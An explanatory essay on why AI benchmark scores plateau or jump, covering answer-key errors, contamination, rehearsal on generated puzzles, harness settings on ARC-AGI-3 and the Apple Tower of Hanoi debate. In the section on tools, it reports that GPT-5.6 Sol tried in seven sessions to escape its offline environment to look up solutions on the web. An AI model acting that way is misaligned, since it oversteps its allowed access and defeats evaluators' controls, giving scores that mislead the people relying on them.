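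Models that tie on one test can differ widely on others. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 both score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but GPT-6 leads by 95.0% to 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and by nearly 100% to 35% on ARC-AGI-3. Different harnesses may account for part of the ARC-AGI-3 gap.

If these models failed tasks at random, their scores would vary a little. Ten identical scores suggest that they fail the same tasks, either because those tasks are unusually hard or because the tasks are faulty. For instance, a task's examples may fit two rules equally well, or its official answer may contain an error. ARC Prize doesn't explain the missing 1.5%. Faulty tasks seem more likely, since the same models now solve more than nine in ten of the harder ARC-AGI-2 tasks, but someone would have to inspect the missed tasks to be sure.

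Faulty questions are fairly common in other tests. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions for graduate-level experts. Its developers had two experts check each of its 546 questions. After seeing the official answers, the experts agreed with them on 80.1% and 85.4% of the questions. *Mapping IQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE*, a page on the LifeArchitect site, quotes the developers' estimate that only 74% of the questions had uncontroversially correct answers. The developers expected a higher share in GPQA Diamond, a filtered set of 198 questions, which Anthropic declared saturated in June 2026.

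Errors in a test's answer key may put the highest score a model can earn by reasoning some way below 100%. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a flawless reasoner should score about 95%. A model that scores 99% has matched several wrong answers, and the simplest explanation is that it had access to the answer key.

It is less clear whether models have reached the ceiling of TrackingAI's offline set. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored 136 on it, as would happen if that were the maximum score. ETtoday doesn't give the maximum, but another GPT-5.6 variant, Luna Max, scored lower.

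If the public formula also applies to the offline set, 136 means 30 right answers out of 35, which leaves five puzzles unsolved. However, CryptoSlate describes the offline set as having 100 questions, which would require a different formula. Sol and Terra may also have tied simply because models from the same company tend to fail the same puzzles. 136 is probably not the maximum, but nobody can be sure unless TrackingAI publishes the number of right answers.

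In a real stall, the best models would keep missing a substantial share of valid questions, and their scores would stay flat on harder tests too.

### Rarity in mathematics competitions

Test makers usually respond to a ceiling by replacing the test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond, two older mathematics tests and the original Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, as legacy evaluations. Its index uses only a hard subset of the second version of CritPt, a physics test. Harder tests leave room for scores to rise, but they make progress difficult to track over time because 60% on a new test can't be compared directly with 95% on an old one.

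Mathematics competitions form a series of increasingly hard tests with published results for people. Dividing the number of Americans who reach each stage in a typical year by the 4.1 million born in a typical year gives that stage's rarity, which can be converted to a "Math IQ" using the bell curve. In the table, the AIME is an invitational exam for strong American high school students, and the IMO is the International Mathematical Olympiad.

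| Result | Americans per year | Rarity | "Math IQ" | First AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for the AIME | about 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 | o1, 2024 |
| IMO team place | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | AlphaProof, 2024 |
| IMO gold medal | about 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
| IMO perfect score | about one every two years | 1 in 8 million | 177 | Celia and dots-note 3.0, 2026 |

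The right-hand column is good evidence against a plateau in competition mathematics. AlphaProof was one point short of a gold medal in 2024. Two years later, the official graders gave both Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note 3.0 a score of 42 out of 42.

The IQ column is much less reliable. It assumes that everyone who could get a perfect score has entered and trained for the competition, but entrants select themselves and the best practise for years. If only one in ten people with enough talent enters and trains, the talent is ten times as common as the medal counts imply, and the IQ figure falls from 177 to 171. If only one in a hundred does, it falls to 163. Nobody knows the right correction. The United States can also send only six people a year, so the seventh-best student has no chance to get a perfect score, however good they are.

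Training is an even bigger problem for the comparison with machines, which may have trained on far more competition problems than any student. Rare skill at one task is also weak evidence of general ability. This method would give a pocket calculator an "Arithmetic IQ" of 195, because it does long division faster than anyone alive.

### A common scale for models and tests

Another approach drops people altogether and compares the models with one another. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. It is item response theory with whole benchmarks in place of single puzzles:

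expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Ho and colleagues estimate all three together from a large table of results, in which most models have scores for only some of the benchmarks.

The method needs models with scores on two benchmarks of different difficulty. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 5% on a hard one. With a = 1 for both, the hard benchmark must be 2.9 units more difficult. If a new model scores 95% on the hard benchmark, its capability is 2.9 units above that benchmark's difficulty and 5.9 units above the old model's capability. On the easy benchmark, the new model would score 99.7%, and an even better successor would score almost the same.

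This lets Epoch continue a trend after individual tests have hit their ceilings, so the index is better than any single test for judging a claim of a general plateau. Ho and colleagues also used the method to look for sudden accelerations in progress.

The index needs at least one benchmark that the best models haven't mastered. If they reached the ceiling on every benchmark, their estimates would be as uncertain as an ability estimate for someone who got 35 out of 35 right. Faulty questions can also distort the index, because its formula is built so that scores approach 100% as models improve. If faulty questions limit scores to 95%, a very strong model looks weaker than it is.

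Like any single score, the index doesn't show where a system is stronger or weaker. Its scale is arbitrary, like Celsius or Fahrenheit, so a score of 166 has meaning only in relation to the benchmarks used to calculate it.

### Tests that AI systems write

People may eventually be unable to write questions that stump the best models. One proposal is to have the models write the questions instead. Human experts would have to be unable to answer them, even with search engines and other software, but able to check the answers easily. A system that could reliably write such questions would be ahead of people in at least one respect.

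As stated, the test is too easy to pass. A computer can instantly multiply two very large prime numbers and ask for the factors of the product. Nobody can find the factors in a reasonable time, though anyone can check them. Posing the question took no intelligence, because the system started from the answer. A later version of the proposal therefore requires the system to solve its own questions without the answer key. Another suggestion is to require a different AI system to solve them.

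Open problems in mathematics already meet most of these conditions. Nobody knows the answers, so a model can't have memorised them, and other people can check a solution. In 2026, AI systems produced a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when a certain kind of function can be reversed. Mathematicians had failed to settle it for more than eighty years, so the disproof is better evidence of ability beyond the human range than a higher score on a matrix test.

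Such results still don't provide a scale. Open problems have no agreed difficulty, and some remain open mainly because few people have tried them. If models set questions for one another, the results could rank them, but a model could raise its rank by choosing subjects in which its rivals are weak. This method also works only where answers are easy to check, which leaves out most questions of judgement.

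## Checking whether the questions were known or rehearsed

A model can score higher just because its training data included the test questions or ones much like them. Researchers call this contamination. It can make a model seem to have got past a plateau when its reasoning hasn't improved. How useful a contaminated score still is depends on what test material was in the training data.

A matrix puzzle might combine the shapes of its first two columns in the third while an arrow makes quarter turns. In an exact leak, the training text contained this exact puzzle and its answer, perhaps from a forum where people compare solutions. The model can answer without working anything out, so its score is not evidence about its reasoning. In a near copy, the training text contained the same puzzle drawn with hearts and hexagons instead of triangles and stars. The model has to match the two puzzles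 and adapt the answer, but it still doesn't have to work out the rule.

Dense rehearsal is harder to judge. The model has never seen the puzzle or a copy of it, but has practised on so many generated puzzles that little about this one is new. Koch and colleagues built their matrices from six rules, with one to five rules per puzzle. If no rule appears twice in a puzzle, there are only 62 possible combinations, so a program that generates a million puzzles would produce an average of about 16,000 for each. For a model trained on them, a new matrix would be much like the fortieth quadratic equation on a student's worksheet. The model does solve the puzzle, but it doesn't have to work out an unfamiliar rule, which is the ability psychologists wanted matrices to measure.

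Keeping the questions secret prevents exact leaks, but it helps against near copies only if the secret questions differ enough from the published ones. It doesn't help against dense rehearsal, because a secret puzzle built from the same six rules is still the kind the model has practised.

### What o3's 20-point gap can prove

In April 2025, o3 scored 136 on the public Mensa Norway puzzles and 116 on the set that Maxim Lott keeps offline. The most obvious explanation for the gap is that the public puzzles leaked into o3's training data. CryptoSlate also suggested that the Mensa format might suit o3 better, and there are at least two other possible explanations.

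Chance is one possible explanation for the gap between o3's public and offline scores. If the offline set also has 35 puzzles and uses the same formula, o3 solved 30 of the public puzzles and about 23 of the offline ones. Treating each set as a random draw from a large pool of equally hard puzzles gives the gap a standard error of about 10 IQ points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 40. A 20-point gap is therefore barely large enough to suggest that anything other than luck was involved. If the offline set has 100 questions, as CryptoSlate wrote, luck is a less likely explanation.

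The other possible explanation for o3's gap is that the offline test is harder. Lott meant it to match the difficulty of Mensa's, but CryptoSlate called it harder a year later. To find out, a group of people would have to take both tests. If they scored 10 points lower on the offline one, difficulty would account for half of o3's gap.

Results for o1 Pro from the same month make a simple leak look less likely. When the puzzles were in words, it scored 15 points higher on the public set, but when they were pictures, it scored 11 points lower on that set. A model that had memorised the public answers should have had some advantage in both formats, unless it couldn't recognise the drawings. Both gaps are small enough that luck could explain much of them.

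The 20-point gap limits how much a leak can have contributed to o3's score. Even if memorised answers account for the whole gap, o3 still scored 116 on puzzles that weren't on the web, which is higher than most people score. A leak also can't fully explain o1's jump in 2024, because o1 kept its lead on the offline questions. The rise in the best offline score, from 116 to 136 by July 2026, needs an explanation other than the public answer key.

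Lott's "offline" puzzles are not entirely offline, though, because he has to send them to a company's servers to test its commercial model. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, treat this as a risk in their own test. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 "semi-private" tasks, which the foundation has never published but has sent to commercial systems, and 120 private tasks, which it has kept from those systems. They describe only the private tasks as theoretically free from leakage. By that standard, Lott's puzzles are semi-private. Nothing suggests that any company has trained on them, but he has sent them to those servers many times.

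### The case that models rehearsed for ARC-AGI

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that dense rehearsal has already happened to its first two tests. The tests' designers had tried to guard against memorisation by giving each task its own logic and keeping the tasks used for official scores off the web. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this was enough for older models, which could do little more than retrieve patterns, but not for reasoning models. A reasoning model can adapt what it has practised to somewhat different tasks, so it needs only enough practice tasks that every secret task closely resembles one of them.

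Nobody has to write those practice tasks by hand. The foundation describes a loop:

1. A model generates new tasks in the ARC style.
2. It tries to solve them, writing out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the solutions. This is easy for ARC tasks, because an answer grid is either right or wrong.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and the improved model starts again.

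The loop can produce millions of tasks. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a model trained on such a dense sample of tasks may barely need to adapt to anything new during the test.

NVIDIA's NVARC team openly used a similar approach to win the foundation's 2025 competition. The team trained a small model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) heavily on generated tasks, then trained it further during the test itself. The model solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at 20 cents each. The result doesn't show how much of that score came from the generated tasks and how much from the training during the test.

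For the big commercial models, the evidence is more indirect. Language models receive ARC tasks as grids of digits, while people see the grids on a screen with a standard colour for each digit. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct colours. Randomly assigning the ten correct colours to the digits would get both right only 1 time in 90.

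So Gemini 3 had almost certainly read ARC material and recognised the format, which is a much weaker finding than dense rehearsal. The public tasks have been online since 2019, along with a lot of code and discussion that uses the same colours, and any model trained on a large part of the web will have picked some of it up. We can't tell from the colour code whether Google generated millions of practice tasks or the model had seen any of the secret ones. The foundation leaves open whether the coverage was intentional or incidental.

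Training on the public tasks is legitimate, because the foundation published 400 of them to teach test takers the format and the basic concepts. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet said that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training set before it scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks. He still said the result showed "novel task adaptation ability".

### Whether practice should count against a model

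People get better with practice too. In the meta-analysis that Warne cites, taking one earlier test raised scores by nearly four IQ points. A chess player who has studied thousands of games can still really play chess, and a model that has practised on grid puzzles and then solves unpublished ones has learned something that carries over to new cases. Chollet and colleagues accept much of this. They call the change brought by reasoning models genuine progress and say these systems have some fluid intelligence.

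This reply is right about skill, but it doesn't make the score a valid measure of fluid reasoning. Psychologists can infer general ability from a person's matrix score because most people have had about the same small amount of practice. A person who had worked through a million matrices would get a very high score, but no psychologist would use it to predict how that person would handle an unfamiliar job. For the same reason, a jump on a rehearsed test shows that a plateau on this kind of puzzle has ended, but not that a plateau in reasoning has.

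Some systems are a useful control because they can't have rehearsed. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts from random numbers for every puzzle and trains only on that puzzle. It has about 76,000 parameters and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. So a system can solve a fair share of the older test without having seen any other task, though this doesn't show how commercial models solve theirs.

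One way to check for rehearsal is to give a model a related test it hasn't practised for. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person would still score over 95% without training. The prediction about people was too optimistic, at least for ordinary testers. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks had scored 97% and 98%, but members of the public got only about two thirds of their ARC-AGI-2 answers right. The two groups aren't closely comparable, but the second test was probably a good deal harder for everyone, so a model's lower score on it can't be due only to a lack of rehearsal.

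### Changing the puzzle and keeping the rule

A more precise test keeps the reasoning in a question the same but changes surface details, such as the names in a story, the numbers, the symbols or the layout. These changes should lower the score of someone who remembers the answer but have little effect on someone who understands the rule.

The best-known early example is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned 100 school arithmetic questions from a public benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions, by anywhere from a fraction of a point to about nine points, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The team also added irrelevant remarks to questions. One question about counting the kiwis somebody picks over three days mentioned that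 five of them were smaller than average, and several models subtracted those five. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost about 17 points on questions with irrelevant remarks.

Adding a distracting remark changes a question more than renaming a character does, because the solver also has to ignore the remark. Some people would be misled by the remark about the kiwis too, so without human scores on the same questions, it is hard to tell how much of the drop in scores reflects a weakness specific to the models.

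In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested people and three GPT models on letter puzzles such as "if a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become?" They then shuffled the alphabet, showed the new order in the question, and asked for the same kind of step. People did nearly as well as before, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell later moved the empty cell in number matrices away from the bottom right corner, which also lowered the models' accuracy much more than people's.

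Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied the same year that the shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to count positions in a list to find the next letter in an unfamiliar order. Language models of the time did this badly. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the puzzles about as well as people. A drop in scores on altered questions may therefore come from weakness in a side skill that the altered questions require.

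Those GPT models are long obsolete, and most of them weren't reasoning models. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with newer systems, using matrix puzzles presented as text. The altered versions had larger grids, a wider range of values, irrelevant features, and values given only as probabilities. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 86.6% to 17.0%, close to guessing, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 fell from 80.6% to 23.2%. The uncertain values caused most of the drop, since reasoning models did fairly well with larger grids and wider ranges. The alterations made the puzzles harder as well as different, so the drop is poor evidence that the models had memorised the originals.

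### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of this kind, in which 18 of the 2026 models answered 544 easy questions about text and pictures. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

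The Google DeepMind team drew up a list of basic abilities from social media posts that mocked AI systems for silly mistakes, then wrote new questions for each ability. It kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if reviewers judged it simple, relatable and surprising for a model to fail. Because the questions were chosen partly for having tripped up leading models, models will score lower on this exam than on a random sample of easy questions.

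To pass a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly on four attempts each, which makes 16 right answers in a row.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Top five models, single attempts | 96% to 98% |
| Top five models, at least one success in four attempts | 100% |
| Top five models, whole families | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, whole families | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 models, whole families | 18.6% |

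GPT-6.2 Astra has the best result, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on families. If its mistakes were spread evenly and independently, it would pass only 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of the families. It does much better because its mistakes cluster. It seems to be almost perfect on more than nine families in ten and to get roughly 70% of the answers right in the rest. A user would see it fail on particular kinds of question rather than at random.

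Most of those failures have little to do with reasoning, since visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Extra thinking time also helped far less on visual questions than on text questions. Analogical reasoning, the category closest to a matrix puzzle, was on the team's original list but had no questions in the end. The exam is therefore weak evidence about whether models reason reliably on IQ-style puzzles.

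The exam also doesn't measure memorisation directly. Its questions were new, and 432 of the 544 remain private (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). If a model fails a variant, it is probably because the model is inconsistent, since it had no opportunity to memorise the original. This makes the exam a useful baseline. A good current model can lose 5 to 15 points on new questions when it has to answer every slightly changed version correctly, so a drop of that size on another test scored the same way isn't proof that its questions leaked.

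Faisal reports that four human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the original questions, below the leading models. For a fair comparison of consistency, people would have to answer whole families of questions four times. They would get bored and make mistakes, and unlike the models, they would remember their earlier answers.

### A procedure for checking a score

Someone who wants to know whether a jump in scores is real can combine these methods.

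Testers can start by keeping some questions private. Most of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the test of expert knowledge, are public, but its developers kept a private set, which Scale Labs says they use to measure overfitting to the public ones. Sending private questions to a company still exposes them. Testers can avoid this by running models with downloadable weights on their own computers. For closed models, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial of cryptographically secure environments that could in principle keep a developer from seeing the questions.

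The private set has to be large enough to show a drop in score. If a model solves about 85% of the puzzles, comparing two sets of 35 can reveal only a drop of 17 percentage points or more. Detecting a drop of 10 points takes about 100 puzzles in each set.

Next, write variants of the old questions that keep the rule, and check that they don't call for a new side skill such as counting through a shuffled alphabet. Give the old and new questions to the models and to people who have seen neither, and subtract the human drop from the model's:

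excess drop = (model's old score − model's new score) − (people's old score − people's new score)

If a model's score falls from 86% to 67% and people's average score falls from 70% to 60%, the model's drop is 9 points larger. Only those 9 points need an explanation other than difficulty. This subtraction is rough when either score is close to 0% or 100%, because scores there have little room to move.

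A final check is to run the same comparison on models whose training ended before the old questions appeared. These models can't have memorised the questions, so any excess drop they show must have another cause.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| People and all models drop about equally | The new questions are harder |
| All models drop more than people, including models older than the test | The changes need something models do badly, such as reading pictures |
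| Only models newer than the test show an excess drop | The old questions or close copies leaked |
| No excess drop on variants, but a large one on a new kind of puzzle | Dense rehearsal, or a skill too narrow to carry over |

The comparison with older models works best for recent tests. Many models predate ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025, but most of them scored so low on it that their scores could hardly fall on a variant. It is probably too late to make the comparison for the Mensa Norway puzzles, because they were already public when Lott first gave them to chatbots in 2024. But giving both of his sets to a few hundred people would be cheap and would show how much of o3's 20-point gap came from a difference in difficulty.

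## Checking whether the system was tested with its full abilities

A model's score can be too high because test questions leaked, or too low because of poor test conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games with no instructions. The same model had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed using only the screen image, and had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. When a score is this inconsistent with a system's other results, the test conditions are the first thing to check.

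### What GPT-5.6 Sol could remember between moves

OpenAI's staff read some of Sol's games and saw it spend a long time on each move while making little progress. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this problem to the ARC Prize Foundation's harness.

Sol writes private reasoning before each reply, and the official harness deleted that reasoning after every move. Suppose Sol's reasoning on move 12 includes a hypothesis that a blue block copies the player's movements, and Sol steps left to test it. On move 13, its input includes the step left, perhaps with a short note, but not the hypothesis or what result would have confirmed it. Sol has to work out the game again from the record of moves.

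The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that limit holds about 42 frames, and an animated move can use several. In a long game, Sol would therefore lose its record of the early moves, when a player learns what the controls do.

OpenAI then ran Sol on the 25 public games with two settings it already used in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. The first keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The second, called compaction, summarizes old history instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. OpenAI estimates that the foundation's average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

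Sol also used only a sixth as many output tokens. A new setup can raise a score simply by letting the model use more computation, but here the model did better while writing less. OpenAI published no separate score for each setting, so we can't tell how much of the 25-point gain came from keeping the reasoning and how much from the summaries.

The official 7.8% comes from a different, harder set, the 55 semi-private games. The fair comparison is 13.3% with 38.3%, a factor of 2.9. Dividing 38.3 by 7.8 gives 4.9, but part of that increase comes from the easier games rather than the settings. The claim in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that Sol's 38.3% beat the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has the same problem, because Opus 5 was scored on the semi-private games.

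### The same models under two harnesses

The foundation now tests leading models in two ways. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward the notes a model saves, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's results on the semi-private games at several levels of reasoning effort, which set how much the model thinks before it answers. The results for three later models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and from the foundation's results page.

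| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, no reasoning | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |

The scores usually quoted for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, are its best in each harness, but they come from different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 points at low effort.

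Claude Fable 5.2's second score is marked "probably" because ARC Prize lists 97.72% without naming the harness. It is almost certainly an adapter score, since the same page shows adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and 97.72% is far above Fable's Standard score.

The harness changes the ranking as well as the scores. Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness but trails it slightly in the adapter, where all three models from late 2026 are so close to the maximum that the test barely separates them. The Standard score partly measures how well a model writes notes for itself, which is a different skill from working out the rules of a game. Someone who saw only that column might wrongly conclude that Google's design had hit a limit at 50%.

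More reasoning effort made almost no difference in the adapter but mostly helped in the Standard harness. Oddly, Astra did better there with no reasoning than with low effort. This may be because the foundation tells the model in its prompt that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn. With private reasoning switched off, Astra may have done its thinking in the reply, which the harness kept.

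Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. But the title overstates the harness's role, because Sol had reached only 38.3% with the same two kinds of setting, on easier games. Constantin also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as much of the coverage did, because those scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain, and the adapter played no part in it.

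### Why the foundation wanted a plain harness

A harness can contain human insight, which gave the foundation a good reason to keep its own minimal. In the extreme case, a program released by the foundation itself scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people made. Most harnesses don't go that far, but a person who has played the games can still write hints into the prompt or supply exactly the tools the games need, and the score then partly measures how clever that person was.

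To see how much this matters, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. *ARC-AGI-3* reports extremely uneven results. In a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with the harness from Duke University. In another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games, let alone to other kinds of work.

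The two results support less than that. Opus 4.6 could evidently read TR87's frames and send valid moves, so its 0% there didn't reflect a limit on the model. But the Duke harness works by letting a model search its own history, so the gain may have come from better memory and involved little human insight. TR87 also isn't one of the three games the foundation lists as the researchers' targets, so the 97.1% suggests that the harness carried over to a new game.

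The foundation's competition later gave stronger evidence that harnesses can carry over to new games. Tufa Labs won the first mid-year prize with a small open model that, in ARC Prize's description, plays by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs then won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, on games that entrants never see. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents test guesses with short runs of moves, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. Frieder couldn't attribute the result to any single part of the system. These teams still designed their systems for ARC-AGI-3, so the foundation is right that such scores are weak evidence of performance on other tasks.

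In his reply to OpenAI, Chollet gave a workable rule for which test setups to allow. According to The Decoder, he rejects harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, and accepts general settings that every customer can use. Companies will then use different settings. Chollet calls this "a potential parity issue" but considers it acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

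### Telling added memory from added answers

Sol has played the public games under at least four arrangements, each giving it more help than the one before.

| What Sol had | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Its own past reasoning and summaries of old history | 38.3% |
| A computer and a log of the game, with no advice about ARC | 73.7% |
| Instructions to write each game's rules as a program, plus a second run of weak games | 95.4% |

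The setup in the second row adds only memory, because everything in the reasoning and the summaries came from Sol's own play. Human testers remember what they were thinking a move ago, so adding memory also makes the comparison with them fairer.

The third row comes from a test by the developer Jeremy Berman, described in 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026). Berman gave models a coding environment, a command for making moves and a file recording what had happened so far. He didn't tell them to write any particular kind of program. Claude Opus 5 wrote 269 programs, including code to read the board in all 25 games, search functions in 23 and working simulators of nine. It scored 96.2%, while Sol scored 73.7% with about three times as many moves.

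Giving a model a computer helps it more than giving it memory but less than giving it the answers. The model still has to devise the program, but the program can then try thousands of sequences of moves without error. The foundation's human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. For this reason, ARC Prize treats Astra's results in a similar setup as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and an IQ-style comparison with those testers would be unfair.

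Tools can also give a system access to the answers. In seven of its 25 sessions, Sol tried to get out of the offline environment to look for solutions on the web, while Opus 5 never did. In a less careful test, Sol's behaviour could have produced a high score that didn't measure reasoning. Someone should read the logs before accepting a result from a system with tools.

The last row is from Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened in the game, and use it to plan. The harness contains human advice, though the advice is about method and would fit many other problems. Zeng and colleagues also reran every game that scored below 80, at a higher effort setting, and kept the better score, so the 95.4% is partly the result of second attempts.

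A tester can classify a change that isn't in this table by tracing where each piece of information in the model's input came from. If the model produced the information or saw it during the game, the change adds memory. If the information came from a person who had studied the games, the change adds at least part of an answer. If the origin is unclear, the tester can run the harness on games its builder has never seen and on a task unrelated to ARC, because extra memory should help with any long task, while hints about the games should help only with the games.

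### Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known claim that reasoning models have hit a limit also depends on test conditions. Shojaee, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* in June 2025. They chose four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, restacking blocks, and taking pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, where no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. The models had to write out every move, and a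 simulator checked the whole list.

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, compared DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3, and tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the reasoning models approached that size, they began to write less reasoning, even with plenty of their output allowance left.

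Shojaee and colleagues then put the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. Scores collapsed at about the same number of discs as before. They took this as a sign that the models have trouble carrying out exact steps as well as finding a solution. That seems right but incomplete, because the procedure is in many programming textbooks. The models probably knew it already, so supplying it may have told them nothing new.

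A model's score can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle, and its mistakes are independent. Its chance of getting every move right is 0.99 raised to the number of moves.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

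On a graph, this looks like a sudden limit at eight or nine discs, even though the model is equally accurate on every move. A person writing out 1,023 moves by hand would probably make mistakes too, and the Apple team didn't test people. A constant error rate doesn't explain why the models reasoned less on the larger puzzles, so that finding is harder to dismiss.

### The replies to Apple

Within days, Alex Lawsen posted *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Anthropic's Claude Opus listed as co-author. The paper made two main objections. The first was that the longest solutions didn't fit in the models' output, and that some models had noticed this and stopped on purpose. When asked for a short program that prints the moves, models could handle 15 discs. The second was that the river crossings with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three have no solution, but Apple had counted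 each of them as a failure.

Lawsen later wrote that he had meant the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. Its objection about impossible crossings is still correct, but it doesn't explain all of the models' failures, because they were already failing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings.

The objection about output length is only partly right, because the limit can't explain failure at ten discs. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, ten discs need roughly 10,000 tokens, 12 need 41,000 and 13 need 82,000. Apple allowed Claude and DeepSeek 64,000. That limit ruled out the 15- and 20-disc puzzles, and it might have ruled out 12 discs for a model that wrote the list of moves in its reasoning and again in its answer.

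Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles a month later in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and their results were also mixed. Models still had trouble at around eight discs, even when the researchers asked for the solution a few steps at a time. When the river crossings were solvable, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. Such a crossing takes many moves but isn't especially hard, because a large enough boat can ferry any number of pairs by repeating a short routine. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle takes.

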